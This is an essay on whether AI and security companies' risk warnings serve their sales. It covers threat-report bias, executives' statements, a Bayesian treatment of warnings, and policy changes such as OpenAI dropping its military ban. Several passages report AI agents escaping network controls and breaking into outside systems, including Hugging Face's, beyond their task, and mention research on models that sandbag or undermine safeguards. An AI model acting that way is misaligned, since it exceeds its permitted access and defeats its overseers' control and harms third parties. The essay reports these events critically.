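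Adobe's customers may explain both concerns. Many are photographers, designers and illustrators who could lose work to image generators or have their style copied. Their anger would threaten Adobe's revenue, so the concerns match its business exposure as well as the remedy it sells. Adobe's published AI principles are accountability, responsibility and transparency, which are too general to allow a useful count of the risks that no Adobe product addresses.

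### Cyber warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI

Cisco mainly sells protection for AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn about people who use AI to attack ordinary computers, and their commercial position is more awkward because their own models can help the attackers.

| Date | Warning | Defensive product or programme |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic reports that a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations | |
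| October 2025 | | OpenAI starts a private trial of Aardvark, an agent that finds flaws in software |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that a Chinese state-backed group used Claude to attack about 30 targets | |
| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that its next models could reach its "High" threshold for cyberattacks | OpenAI describes plans to give trusted defenders more access |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as having reached "High" for the first time | OpenAI launches the access programme; Anthropic previews a tool that scans customers' code |
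| April 2026 | Anthropic says its Mythos model is too dangerous for general release | Anthropic gives selected companies access so they can find and fix flaws |

The companies often published warnings and remedies close together, sometimes in the same announcement, so they can easily appear to be creating demand for their own products. A business that hears hackers have powerful AI may decide it needs powerful AI too. Anthropic and OpenAI could profit from both the technology and the defence against it.

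The other reading is that the companies were building a defence they had long said the world would need. OpenAI included cyberattacks in the first version of its safety framework in December 2023, almost two years before the Aardvark trial. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether someone plans to exploit it or fix it, so a company that expects its models to help attackers has a good reason to give defenders a head start. Anthropic also gave up immediate sales by limiting access to Mythos, although the restriction attracted publicity and introduced large companies to the model.

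Comparing the weight Anthropic gives to cyberattacks and to biological weapons helps a little, because it sells no defence against biological weapons. If it stressed risks mainly to sell remedies, we would expect it to give cyberattacks more weight. But its voluntary policy sets thresholds for biological weapons and not for cyberattacks, and its September system card gives biological weapons slightly more space. This counts against sales as the main reason for its choice of risks, though Anthropic might still promote one risk to customers while emphasising another in technical documents.

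Some of the warnings also make the companies look bad. According to Cisco's account of its framework revision, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents, running with reduced safeguards, had got around network controls and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognised they were acting outside their task. A company would be unlikely to choose this example to advertise its security tools, but Cisco could use it to illustrate the new category in its own framework.

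### How security companies chose which hackers to report

The closest precedent comes from cybersecurity. Security companies publish free reports about hackers, and scholars and governments rely on them because few other data exist. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, asked whether these reports give a fair picture of who hackers attack. They expected companies to neglect civil society, which includes activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations, because these groups can rarely pay for expensive protection.

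Maschmeyer and colleagues explain the incentive by looking at what security companies sell. A free report advertises more detailed private reports and customised protection. Customers can't easily measure how well a company would protect them, so the company demonstrates its skill by analysing an impressive attack. The researchers used earlier research, public statements and one formal interview to identify three things that make an attack attractive to report: an unusual method, a prominent victim and a well-known attacker. The theft of an activist's password through a fake email may have none of these.

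The study covered 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres, such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, wrote the other 71. The researchers recorded the victims, the countries involved and the suspected attackers, and used data from a helpline run by the digital rights group Access Now.

Only 82 of the 629 company reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of 22 and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it in passing. Companies also wrote little about the spyware that private firms sell to governments. Eight reports traced its use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Yet Citizen Lab had found infrastructure for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

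The companies' reports also concentrated on certain places and attackers. In Africa, they covered three attacks on civil society, all in Egypt. The independent centres covered 12 in five countries, despite publishing far fewer reports. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases, and their other suspects included Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. Most security companies were based in North America, where potential customers were likely to worry most about America's rivals.

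These totals don't prove that companies underreported threats to civil society, because nobody knows what share of attacks target it. If 13% of attacks were aimed at civil society, 13% of reports might be a fair share. The independent centres can't provide the true figure either, because they look for such attacks. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that bias and say their data can't establish what caused the pattern.

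Tracking particular hacking groups gets closer to an answer. APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 company reports, 15 of which mentioned civil society. But one company's investigation of the group's fake emails in 2016 found that activists, journalists and similar targets made up 36% of all targets, second only to the military. Citizen Lab found 21% in a related campaign. If civil society was targeted that often, one would expect far more than a quarter of the reports to mention it.

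Another case suggests that companies sometimes had evidence that civil society was targeted and didn't discuss it. Five company reports covered a group called Tropic Trooper, and none mentioned civil society. One, from the security company Trend Micro, listed the group's targets as government, healthcare, transport and high technology. But its technical evidence included a web address containing "tibetnews", a clue to the Tibetan activists whom Citizen Lab had identified as targets.

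A third campaign used simple methods against Tibetan activists, and Citizen Lab estimated that it cost about $1,000. No company report covered it. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, a company wrote about the same attackers, whose methods had become more sophisticated. This supports the idea that companies' reporting depends on whether the method is interesting as well as whether the victim is wealthy.

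Maschmeyer and colleagues describe the pattern as neglect rather than deliberate discrimination. They recommend more independent research and more funding for it, which would also benefit Citizen Lab, which co-author Deibert directs. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and the team has published its data.

The study suggests looking at who pays the companies that publish AI risk lists, as well as at which risks appear. Cisco and IBM are paid by businesses that deploy AI, not by the job applicants those businesses' software rejects. But adding a heading to a list takes much less work than investigating an attack, so bias in AI lists may be easier to find in how thoroughly they cover each risk. IBM includes harm to affected communities in its Atlas but has automated scores for prompt injection, which worries its customers more directly.

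### Expertise, outside lists and the choice of cases

Security companies have a reasonable reply to the charge of bias. In an article about the study, Cybersecurity Dive noted that a company may concentrate on its core mission and on subjects where it has direct expertise. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser argued that if society finds that focus inadequate, publicly funded bodies should fill the gap. Maschmeyer and colleagues doubt that governments can fill it, because state security agencies are among the main attackers of civil society.

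Expertise could explain most of Cisco's list too. Chang and colleagues say that MITRE and another non-profit, OWASP, already cover attacks on AI systems, so Cisco's emphasis on such attacks is not unique to companies with a product to sell. The commercial explanation is stronger for the material Cisco added on harmful content and supply chains, since its product covers both. But Cisco would also have learned about those subjects while building the product.

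IBM's list is even more closely connected to outside lists. IBM's open-source tools link Atlas entries to risks identified by MIT, OWASP and the American standards agency NIST, and to a list from Credo AI, which also sells governance software. The Atlas entry on environmental harm, for example, matches one of NIST's. These links make it easier for customers to use a competitor's list, which a company wouldn't do if it wanted them to use only its own. But the links don't show where IBM first got each risk, because IBM could have added them after writing its list.

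*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks IBM's Atlas among the most practical published frameworks. That praise needs some care as well, because IBM's tools also include the Eticas list. The paper also makes the useful criticism that IBM organises risks by stage of development, while regulators organise them by type of harm. IBM's arrangement suits the developers who use its software, but it makes the list harder to check against the law.

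This comparison includes only companies that sell remedies and talk publicly about the matching risks, so it shows that such matches exist but not how common they are. Even security companies sometimes mention risks that don't closely match what they sell, for example when Fortinet mentions job displacement. A fairer test would choose security and governance companies at random and include those that publish no list.

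## What executives say about AI risk

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged AI developers to slow down. The same month Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said there was no chance that AI would end the world by 2030. Companies rarely disagree so openly in their formal lists of risks. Executives have more freedom in interviews and essays than their lawyers have in a filing, so interviews and essays should show both commercial motives and personal convictions more clearly.

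The table covers the main public positions of six executives in 2025 and 2026. The last column helps to separate conviction from sales motives.

| Executive | Risks stressed | Risks dismissed or played down | Firm's main revenue | Does the view predate the business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Loss of control, misuse, job losses, seizure of power | The idea that catastrophe is inevitable | Model access, mainly for businesses | Partly: he wrote about AI accidents in 2016 |
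| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Very powerful models, fraud | Water and energy used by ChatGPT | ChatGPT subscriptions and model access | Yes, on extinction: he warned of it in early 2015 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI that seems conscious | The idea that today's AI is conscious | Business software and cloud computing | His general worries predate his job at Microsoft, but not his AI career |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Fear that slows the use of AI | Extinction, mass job losses | Chips for AI data centres | No sign that it does |
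| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Reliance on closed American models, poorly contained agents | Human-level AI as a threat | AI tools built for individual companies | No sign that it does |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | Reliance on a few providers, cyberattacks, job losses | Extinction | Models that customers run on their own systems | No sign that it does |

### Warnings about the speaker's own products

Amodei warns about several harms that Anthropic's own sales could cause. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses the risks that AI could escape human control and that people, including those who run AI companies, could use it to seize power. These warnings count against the idea that companies leave out risks to protect themselves. But the jobs forecast isn't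 clearly against his interest, because an employer could read it as an estimate of how much Claude might save in wages.

Amodei and Altman both now say that the most advanced American models are dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Altman has also warned of a nearer danger. He told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that a wave of fraud was coming because AI can imitate people's voices well enough to fool banks. OpenAI doesn't sell a remedy for this, but Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, which scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human. A researcher who looked only at OpenAI's products would miss this possible match between the risk Altman named and a remedy his other company offers.

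Altman says less about the resources his product uses. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that an average ChatGPT question uses about one-fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Even if that is right, total water use depends on how many questions people ask, and OpenAI earns more as that number grows.

Suleyman's main warning is about chatbots that seem to be people. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, published in August 2025, he argued that developers would soon be able to build AI that appears conscious, and that users would grow attached to it and demand rights for it. He wanted companies to avoid designing such systems. Avoiding them costs Microsoft less than it would cost a company that sells AI companions, because Microsoft earns most of its revenue from business software and cloud computing.

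But Suleyman then ran Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, and his previous company had made a deliberately warm and supportive chatbot, so he was warning about something close to his own work. Selling to businesses doesn't explain the difference between his view and Anthropic's either. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, yet its system card includes a long discussion of its model's possible welfare, a subject Suleyman considers premature and dangerous.

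### Warnings about other people's products

Huang mostly warns that fear of AI is harmful. In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He said scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also prefers existing laws to new AI regulation. These views are an exposure match, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if fear or regulation slowed the industry. In May he had told an audience at the Milken Institute (2026) that the use of Nvidia's processors was "going through the roof".

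Self-interest may not fully explain Huang's position. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Huang is promoting his own business but is also a sincere optimist, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia also supplies chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, so if talk of extinction brought those companies more money, they could spend some of it with Nvidia. That would give Huang a commercial reason to welcome the talk he condemns.

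Jensen Huang doesn't dismiss every danger. By October, Nvidia was working to prevent more security breaches by AI agents, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. So Nvidia takes seriously a danger that it can offer to reduce.

Mensch's warnings are tied even more directly to what his company sells. In July he urged businesses to choose open models because, he said, closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, describes this as a pitch that leads customers to Mistral. In September Mensch told CNBC that companies need systems to contain their AI agents, and added that Mistral gives its customers tools to monitor theirs (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mistral is also one of the few European companies that build frontier models. In October Mensch warned that Europe would be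 left with leftovers if it stopped building them (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

In the CNBC interview, Mensch also accused some of his competitors of using the American safety debate to cover up their negligence. The charge has some basis, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both entered outside computer systems without permission. But Mistral hadn't published the safety framework it promised by June 2026, and a company that makes this accusation should be able to show outsiders its own precautions.

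Mensch has been consistent since at least November 2023, when he opposed a European plan to regulate the models behind AI products. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared such models to a programming language, arguing that governments ban malware but don't regulate the language it is written in. The argument is respectable, but it also suits Mistral, because regulating uses instead of models would put the burden mainly on customers rather than on the companies that make the models. Five months later he said he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, according to *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024). He had already founded Mistral by then, so the dates don't show whether his views came from belief or business interest.

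Gomez's main concern is that democracies rely on too few AI companies. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, Gomez (2026) responded that countries shouldn't rent AI from providers that can switch it off, and called this "exactly why we built Cohere". He offered governments three tests of independence: control over the model, control over the data, and the ability to keep running if the supplier shuts down. Cohere designs its private installations for customers with these requirements. As part of the same strategy, Cohere agreed in April to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

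Gomez's sales motive doesn't make him wrong, since the risk he describes had just become real for Anthropic's customers. He also stresses risks that Cohere doesn't reduce. In 2023 he called debates about extinction a distraction and worried instead about fake social media accounts and medical advice from chatbots (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*). To counter the fake accounts, he proposed verifying that users are human, a service that Cohere doesn't sell but Altman's other company does.

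Gomez's comments on work are the strongest evidence against a purely commercial reading, because he names a harm that could follow directly from what Cohere sells. In an interview for Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), he predicted that machines would take over much of the routine work in finance and similar industries. He said he was concerned about employment and that governments should prepare retraining and perhaps job guarantees in case AI displaces more people than earlier machines did, though he remains hopeful that it won't.

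### The argument that danger sells

Huang, Mensch and Gomez all suspect that some AI companies issue warnings out of self-interest. Serazio (2026) makes this case most fully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He studies media at Boston College and has no AI product to sell. He argues that AI companies need huge investments, which investors will make only if they think the technology is extraordinarily powerful. A company that says its product might destroy humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful enough to do ordinary office work. He accepts that the risks may be real and that the speakers may not intend to advertise.

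In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list more ways talk of extinction can help a company. It can make the work sound important to recruits. It can persuade governments that only the companies understand the danger, which gives executives influence over the rules. It can also draw attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. They add that academics and charities that repeat the warnings may unintentionally help the companies. Bristow and colleagues don't measure any of these possible benefits.

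The timing of some warnings fits the investment argument. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares. But building a more capable model also gives a company a new reason to worry, so the warnings could have come at the same time even if the companies weren't thinking about investors.

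In July Anthropic used fear in an advertisement. It showed a burning house and a cemetery while voices asked whether people can trust AI and who would stop it if necessary (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions". This is a very clear remedy match because the advertisement offers Anthropic's concern as a reason to trust Anthropic. People including Altman mocked it, so it may not have sold much.

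Most AI advertising doesn't seem to stress danger. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials, and the themes he reports include empowerment and efficiency. If danger were the best way to sell AI, one would expect more commercials to feature it. Investors may respond to a different message from customers, but he didn't test that.

The argument about AI rules depends on who pays for them. An outside safety audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so it would take a larger share of the small company's income. Mensch accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a September essay on Cohere's website, Gomez calls the leading developers a cartel. He compares their plans with a 1975 American decision that gave three credit-rating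 agencies official status. He writes that there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage investments that helped cause the financial crisis.

At the G7 summit in June, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with companies through a common system for setting standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Whether this would protect the largest companies depends on the details. California's law applies its main duties only to large developers, and such a rule can't do much to keep small competitors out. Gomez's company also stands to gain if governments distrust its larger competitors, so his essay needs the same scrutiny as the executives' proposal.

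Critics of the industry argue more often than its executives do that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers such as the use of AI to kill people in war. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also thinks the focus on extinction has made it harder to deal with harms that are already happening. The six executives' statements support this argument only in part. Altman plays down his product's use of water, but Amodei talks about job losses at least as bluntly as most critics, and Huang dismisses both extinction and mass job losses.

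### What the argument leaves out

Some of the people who warn about AI did so before they could profit from it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. That paper is weaker evidence because it is mainly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot breaking things, with little on extinction. Still, the dates are evidence against Ball's claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. As early as 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines and might escape control.

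An early belief can show that a speaker is sincere, but money may still influence what they say now. Investors may prefer to fund founders whose fears make the technology sound valuable. A founder can also hold the same belief for ten years but talk about it more often in the months before a share sale.

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, says people at AI companies are more afraid than they express publicly. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives soften their language to sound sensible. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is well placed to know what people there believe. Marcus accepts him as a witness to those beliefs but rejects his forecast. Coxon's account suggests that the executives are sincere, though they could still be wrong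 about the danger.

Warnings can also reduce a company's sales. An executive who tells governments that a model is dangerous gives them a reason to restrict it and customers a reason to buy from another company. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows how serious a restriction can be, though Amodei's warnings may not have caused it. Within days, Gomez cited the withdrawal as a reason to buy AI that nobody but the customer can switch off.

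Another problem with the argument is that the critics have financial motives too. If such a motive were enough to discredit a statement about AI risk, it would discredit their dismissals as well as the warnings. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accuses AI leaders of having ulterior motives. Huang himself earns more if governments ignore those leaders. Mensch has no plans to slow Mistral's development, and Mistral could catch up more easily if its competitors slowed theirs. Cohere says it isn't trying to compete at the very frontier, so it loses little when Gomez calls frontier developers a cartel.

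### How much a warning should count

A reader can allow for a speaker's motives without ignoring the speaker. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some particular risk is real, and then an executive warns about it. How far your belief should move depends on two probabilities: a, the chance that this person would give the warning if the risk were real, and b, the chance that they would give it if the risk were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

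P(real | warning) = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

The numbers below are invented.

| Speaker | a | b | Calculation | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) | 50% |
| Gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) | 27% |
| Loses from warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04) | 67% |

Of the three speakers, the one who gains from warning is the most likely to warn about a real danger, but their warning is the weakest evidence of one because they would often warn even if there were no danger. The speaker who loses by warning stays silent about a real danger more than half the time. When they do warn, it is strong evidence of danger because they are unlikely to raise a false alarm.

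Even a warning from a speaker who gains by giving it raises your belief in the risk, from 20% to 27%. Your belief would stay the same only if the speaker were equally likely to give the warning whether or not the risk was real. Much of the argument about whether warnings help sell AI is therefore about b, the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the risk were not real. If you think that chance is 30% instead of 60%, your belief should rise to 43%.

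The same method works for dismissals. If the speaker who loses from warning dismisses the risk whenever they don't warn about it, they will dismiss a real risk 60% of the time and an unreal one 95% of the time. Their dismissal should therefore lower your belief that the risk is real only from 20% to 14%, while a dismissal from the speaker with no stake would lower it to 6%. If Huang resembles the speaker who loses, his claim that the risk is zero should reassure people only slightly.

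Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their views separately. Two independent warnings from speakers who stand to gain would raise your belief to 36%, but it would stay at 27% if the second speaker was only repeating the first. Amodei and Altman worked together at OpenAI until 2020 and now run competing companies with similar products and investors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

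Altman has warned about AI since 2015, which makes it less likely that he invented his fear to sell ChatGPT. But he would probably warn about it again this year whatever the latest models could do, so another general warning is weak evidence about those models. A specific new fact, such as Anthropic's admission to investors that its models had broken into outside systems, is stronger evidence.

The hardest part is deciding which row of the table a speaker belongs in. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs may alarm workers and politicians, which would make it a warning against his interest and raise your belief to 67%. If the forecast mainly attracts employers who want to cut their wage bills, your belief should be 27%.

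## Statements that cost money and positions that changed

Most evidence about companies' risk lists fits several explanations. A position that loses the company money is more revealing, since a company that cared only about sales would probably drop it. Changes of position within one company also help narrow the explanations, because its culture and most of its staff stay the same from one month to the next. The cause is more likely to be something that did change, such as the market, the law or the evidence about the risk.

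### Three limits that companies removed

| Document and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, 10 January 2024 | Bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Bans harming people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
| Google's AI principles, 4 February 2025 | Google won't build weapons, or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms" | Google will respect international law and human rights, and weigh benefits against risks |
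| OpenAI's safety framework, 15 April 2025 | Persuasion is one of four tracked risks | OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies |

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use without announcing it. When The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days later, the company said it had wanted a "clearer" and "more readable" policy. It also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it hadn't been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses covered such projects.

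The ban was ambiguous, because protecting open-source software isn't warfare even if a military agency pays for it. But OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for defensive work. Instead it removed the whole ban, at a time when the Pentagon was eager to find uses for language models. Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was already reselling OpenAI's software.

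OpenAI's stated reason is almost the same as the commercial one, since a company that wants to discuss national security work with the Pentagon presumably wants it as a customer. OpenAI offered no evidence that military use had become safer. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had flagged the risk of military use in a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. OpenAI did say that its ban on using or developing weapons still applied to armed forces.

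Google's pledge was partly a response to pressure from its own staff. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees petitioned in April 2018 against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google published the pledge in June, days after confirming that it wouldn't renew the contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The pledge gave up some military revenue but probably helped Google keep its engineers. It still allowed other military work, and Google named cybersecurity, training and recruitment as examples.

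Google's 2018 principles ruled out four kinds of AI. Google has kept two of these bans in a weaker form, as promises to weigh benefits against harm and to respect international law. It has dropped the explicit bans on AI for weapons and surveillance, the two kinds with the most obvious government customers.

In *Responsible AI*, Google says that AI has become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies now publish principles of their own. It also says that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies that share their values should work with them to support national security. Google may sincerely believe this, but national security is also a market for its AI.

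Google's old list was still in place on 30 January 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google replaced it five days later, only weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes. The timing fits a wish to win government contracts about as well as a wish to please a new government. Seven years had also passed since the pledge, so many of the employees who demanded it may have left. It is therefore less safe to assume that Google's culture stayed the same than that OpenAI's did in the other two cases.

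On the same day, Google updated another list of risks, its safety framework, to cover AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. So Google loosened its rules about what it could sell while adding to its rules about how it tests models.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Of the three changes, the removal of persuasion is the hardest to attribute to money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated persuasion on four levels. A "medium" model could write as convincingly as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A "high" one could dramatically affect elections, and a "critical" one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

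OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) rated the research tool medium risk for persuasion. Under the rules at the time, a rating one level higher would have blocked its release. OpenAI removed the persuasion category seven weeks later, so a commercial motive is plausible.

However, the tool was also rated medium for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI kept tracking those risks. The new framework lets OpenAI release models that reach the "High" threshold if it has sufficient safeguards, so a higher persuasion rating would no longer have automatically blocked a release. Safeguards against persuasion would have been awkward to design, though, because people pay for models that write convincingly.

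Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that outsiders disagreed about the motive. Oren Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. He founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, so his concern fits his own work, though that doesn't make it wrong. Gary Marcus blamed competitive pressure and pointed to OpenAI's plans for a social media platform. An anonymous safety researcher who worked elsewhere thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of weapons.

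A draft of the EU's code of practice had also made testing for disinformation voluntary, so OpenAI wasn't alone in moving away from such tests. Google, which depends far more on advertising, has since added manipulation to its own framework, so a company can profit from persuasion and still list it as a danger.

OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for tracked risks, but doesn't say which of the five it fails. This also leaves unexplained why persuasion isn't on the framework's second list, which is for dangers that fail the criteria but could still cause severe harm and need research. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list.

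OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work better against propaganda than a laboratory test would. But the old rule could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a product, whereas the limits on campaigning apply to customers and the investigations begin after release.

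An OpenAI paper seemed to link the company's persuasion research to its decision not to offer deep research through its developer interface. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI then said that it had worded the paper incorrectly and that the research and the decision were separate. Difficulty in measuring persuasion therefore seems at least as likely a cause as revenue, but commercial interest better explains the end of the military ban.

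All three changes removed a limit on the company itself, but these are cases that reporters noticed, and reporters are more likely to cover deletions than additions. OpenAI's April update also added research on models that deliberately do badly in tests or undermine their own safeguards. To find out whether companies drop limits mainly where there are buyers, someone would have to compare every version of their policies and count the additions too.

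### Anthropic's new commitment in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. The nearest commercial event was Anthropic's share sale. The company published its prospectus about six weeks after Amodei's statement, and the headline of PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) mentioned the two events together.

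Investors might value a company that looks careful, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt a leading developer less than one trying to catch up. But other events were closer in time to what Amodei wrote. Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic four days earlier, and AI agents had recently broken into outside websites. Anthropic had also filed confidentially in June for its listing, so the sale did not depend on what Amodei wrote.

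Giving evaluators access is better evidence of Anthropic's concern than the call to slow down. Anthropic can do it without waiting for its competitors, and outsiders working inside the company may find things it would rather keep private.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers, but it kept two limits. Its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also built safeguards into the models.

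In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using them, according to Nolan.

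A loss is evidence of conviction only if the company expected it, as Anthropic did. Before the deadline, the Pentagon had threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and apply the supply-chain label, according to Tom's Hardware. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had also talked of forcing the company to hand over its technology.

The contract was the smaller part of the cost. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours, though it was a smaller company in February. Anthropic stood to lose more from the label, because it also affected contractors that used Claude in the department's systems. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of lost revenue and disruption from the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that Anthropic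 expects some customers to demand extra protection in their contracts and fears harm to its reputation even if it wins in court.

The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September an appeals panel in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

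On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

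The refusal may also have benefited Anthropic. AI researchers are scarce, and many of them seem to share its view. On the day Amodei explained the refusal, more than 100 Google workers asked their own company for similar limits. Business customers may trust a supplier that keeps to its terms under pressure, though the prospectus suggests that others will hesitate. The limit on weapons also protects Anthropic from blame if its model would have chosen the wrong target. Amodei argued that frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

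Accepting the Pentagon's wording would have been easier commercially. The department's spokesman said it only wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and had no interest in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic could have agreed, kept the contract, and told its staff that nobody planned to use Claude for either.

A general dislike of military work doesn't explain the refusal either. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) boasts that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, and says the department uses Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation. Sincere objection to two particular uses seems the best explanation, and easier recruitment is a plausible added benefit.

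### Moonshot's weaker hacker

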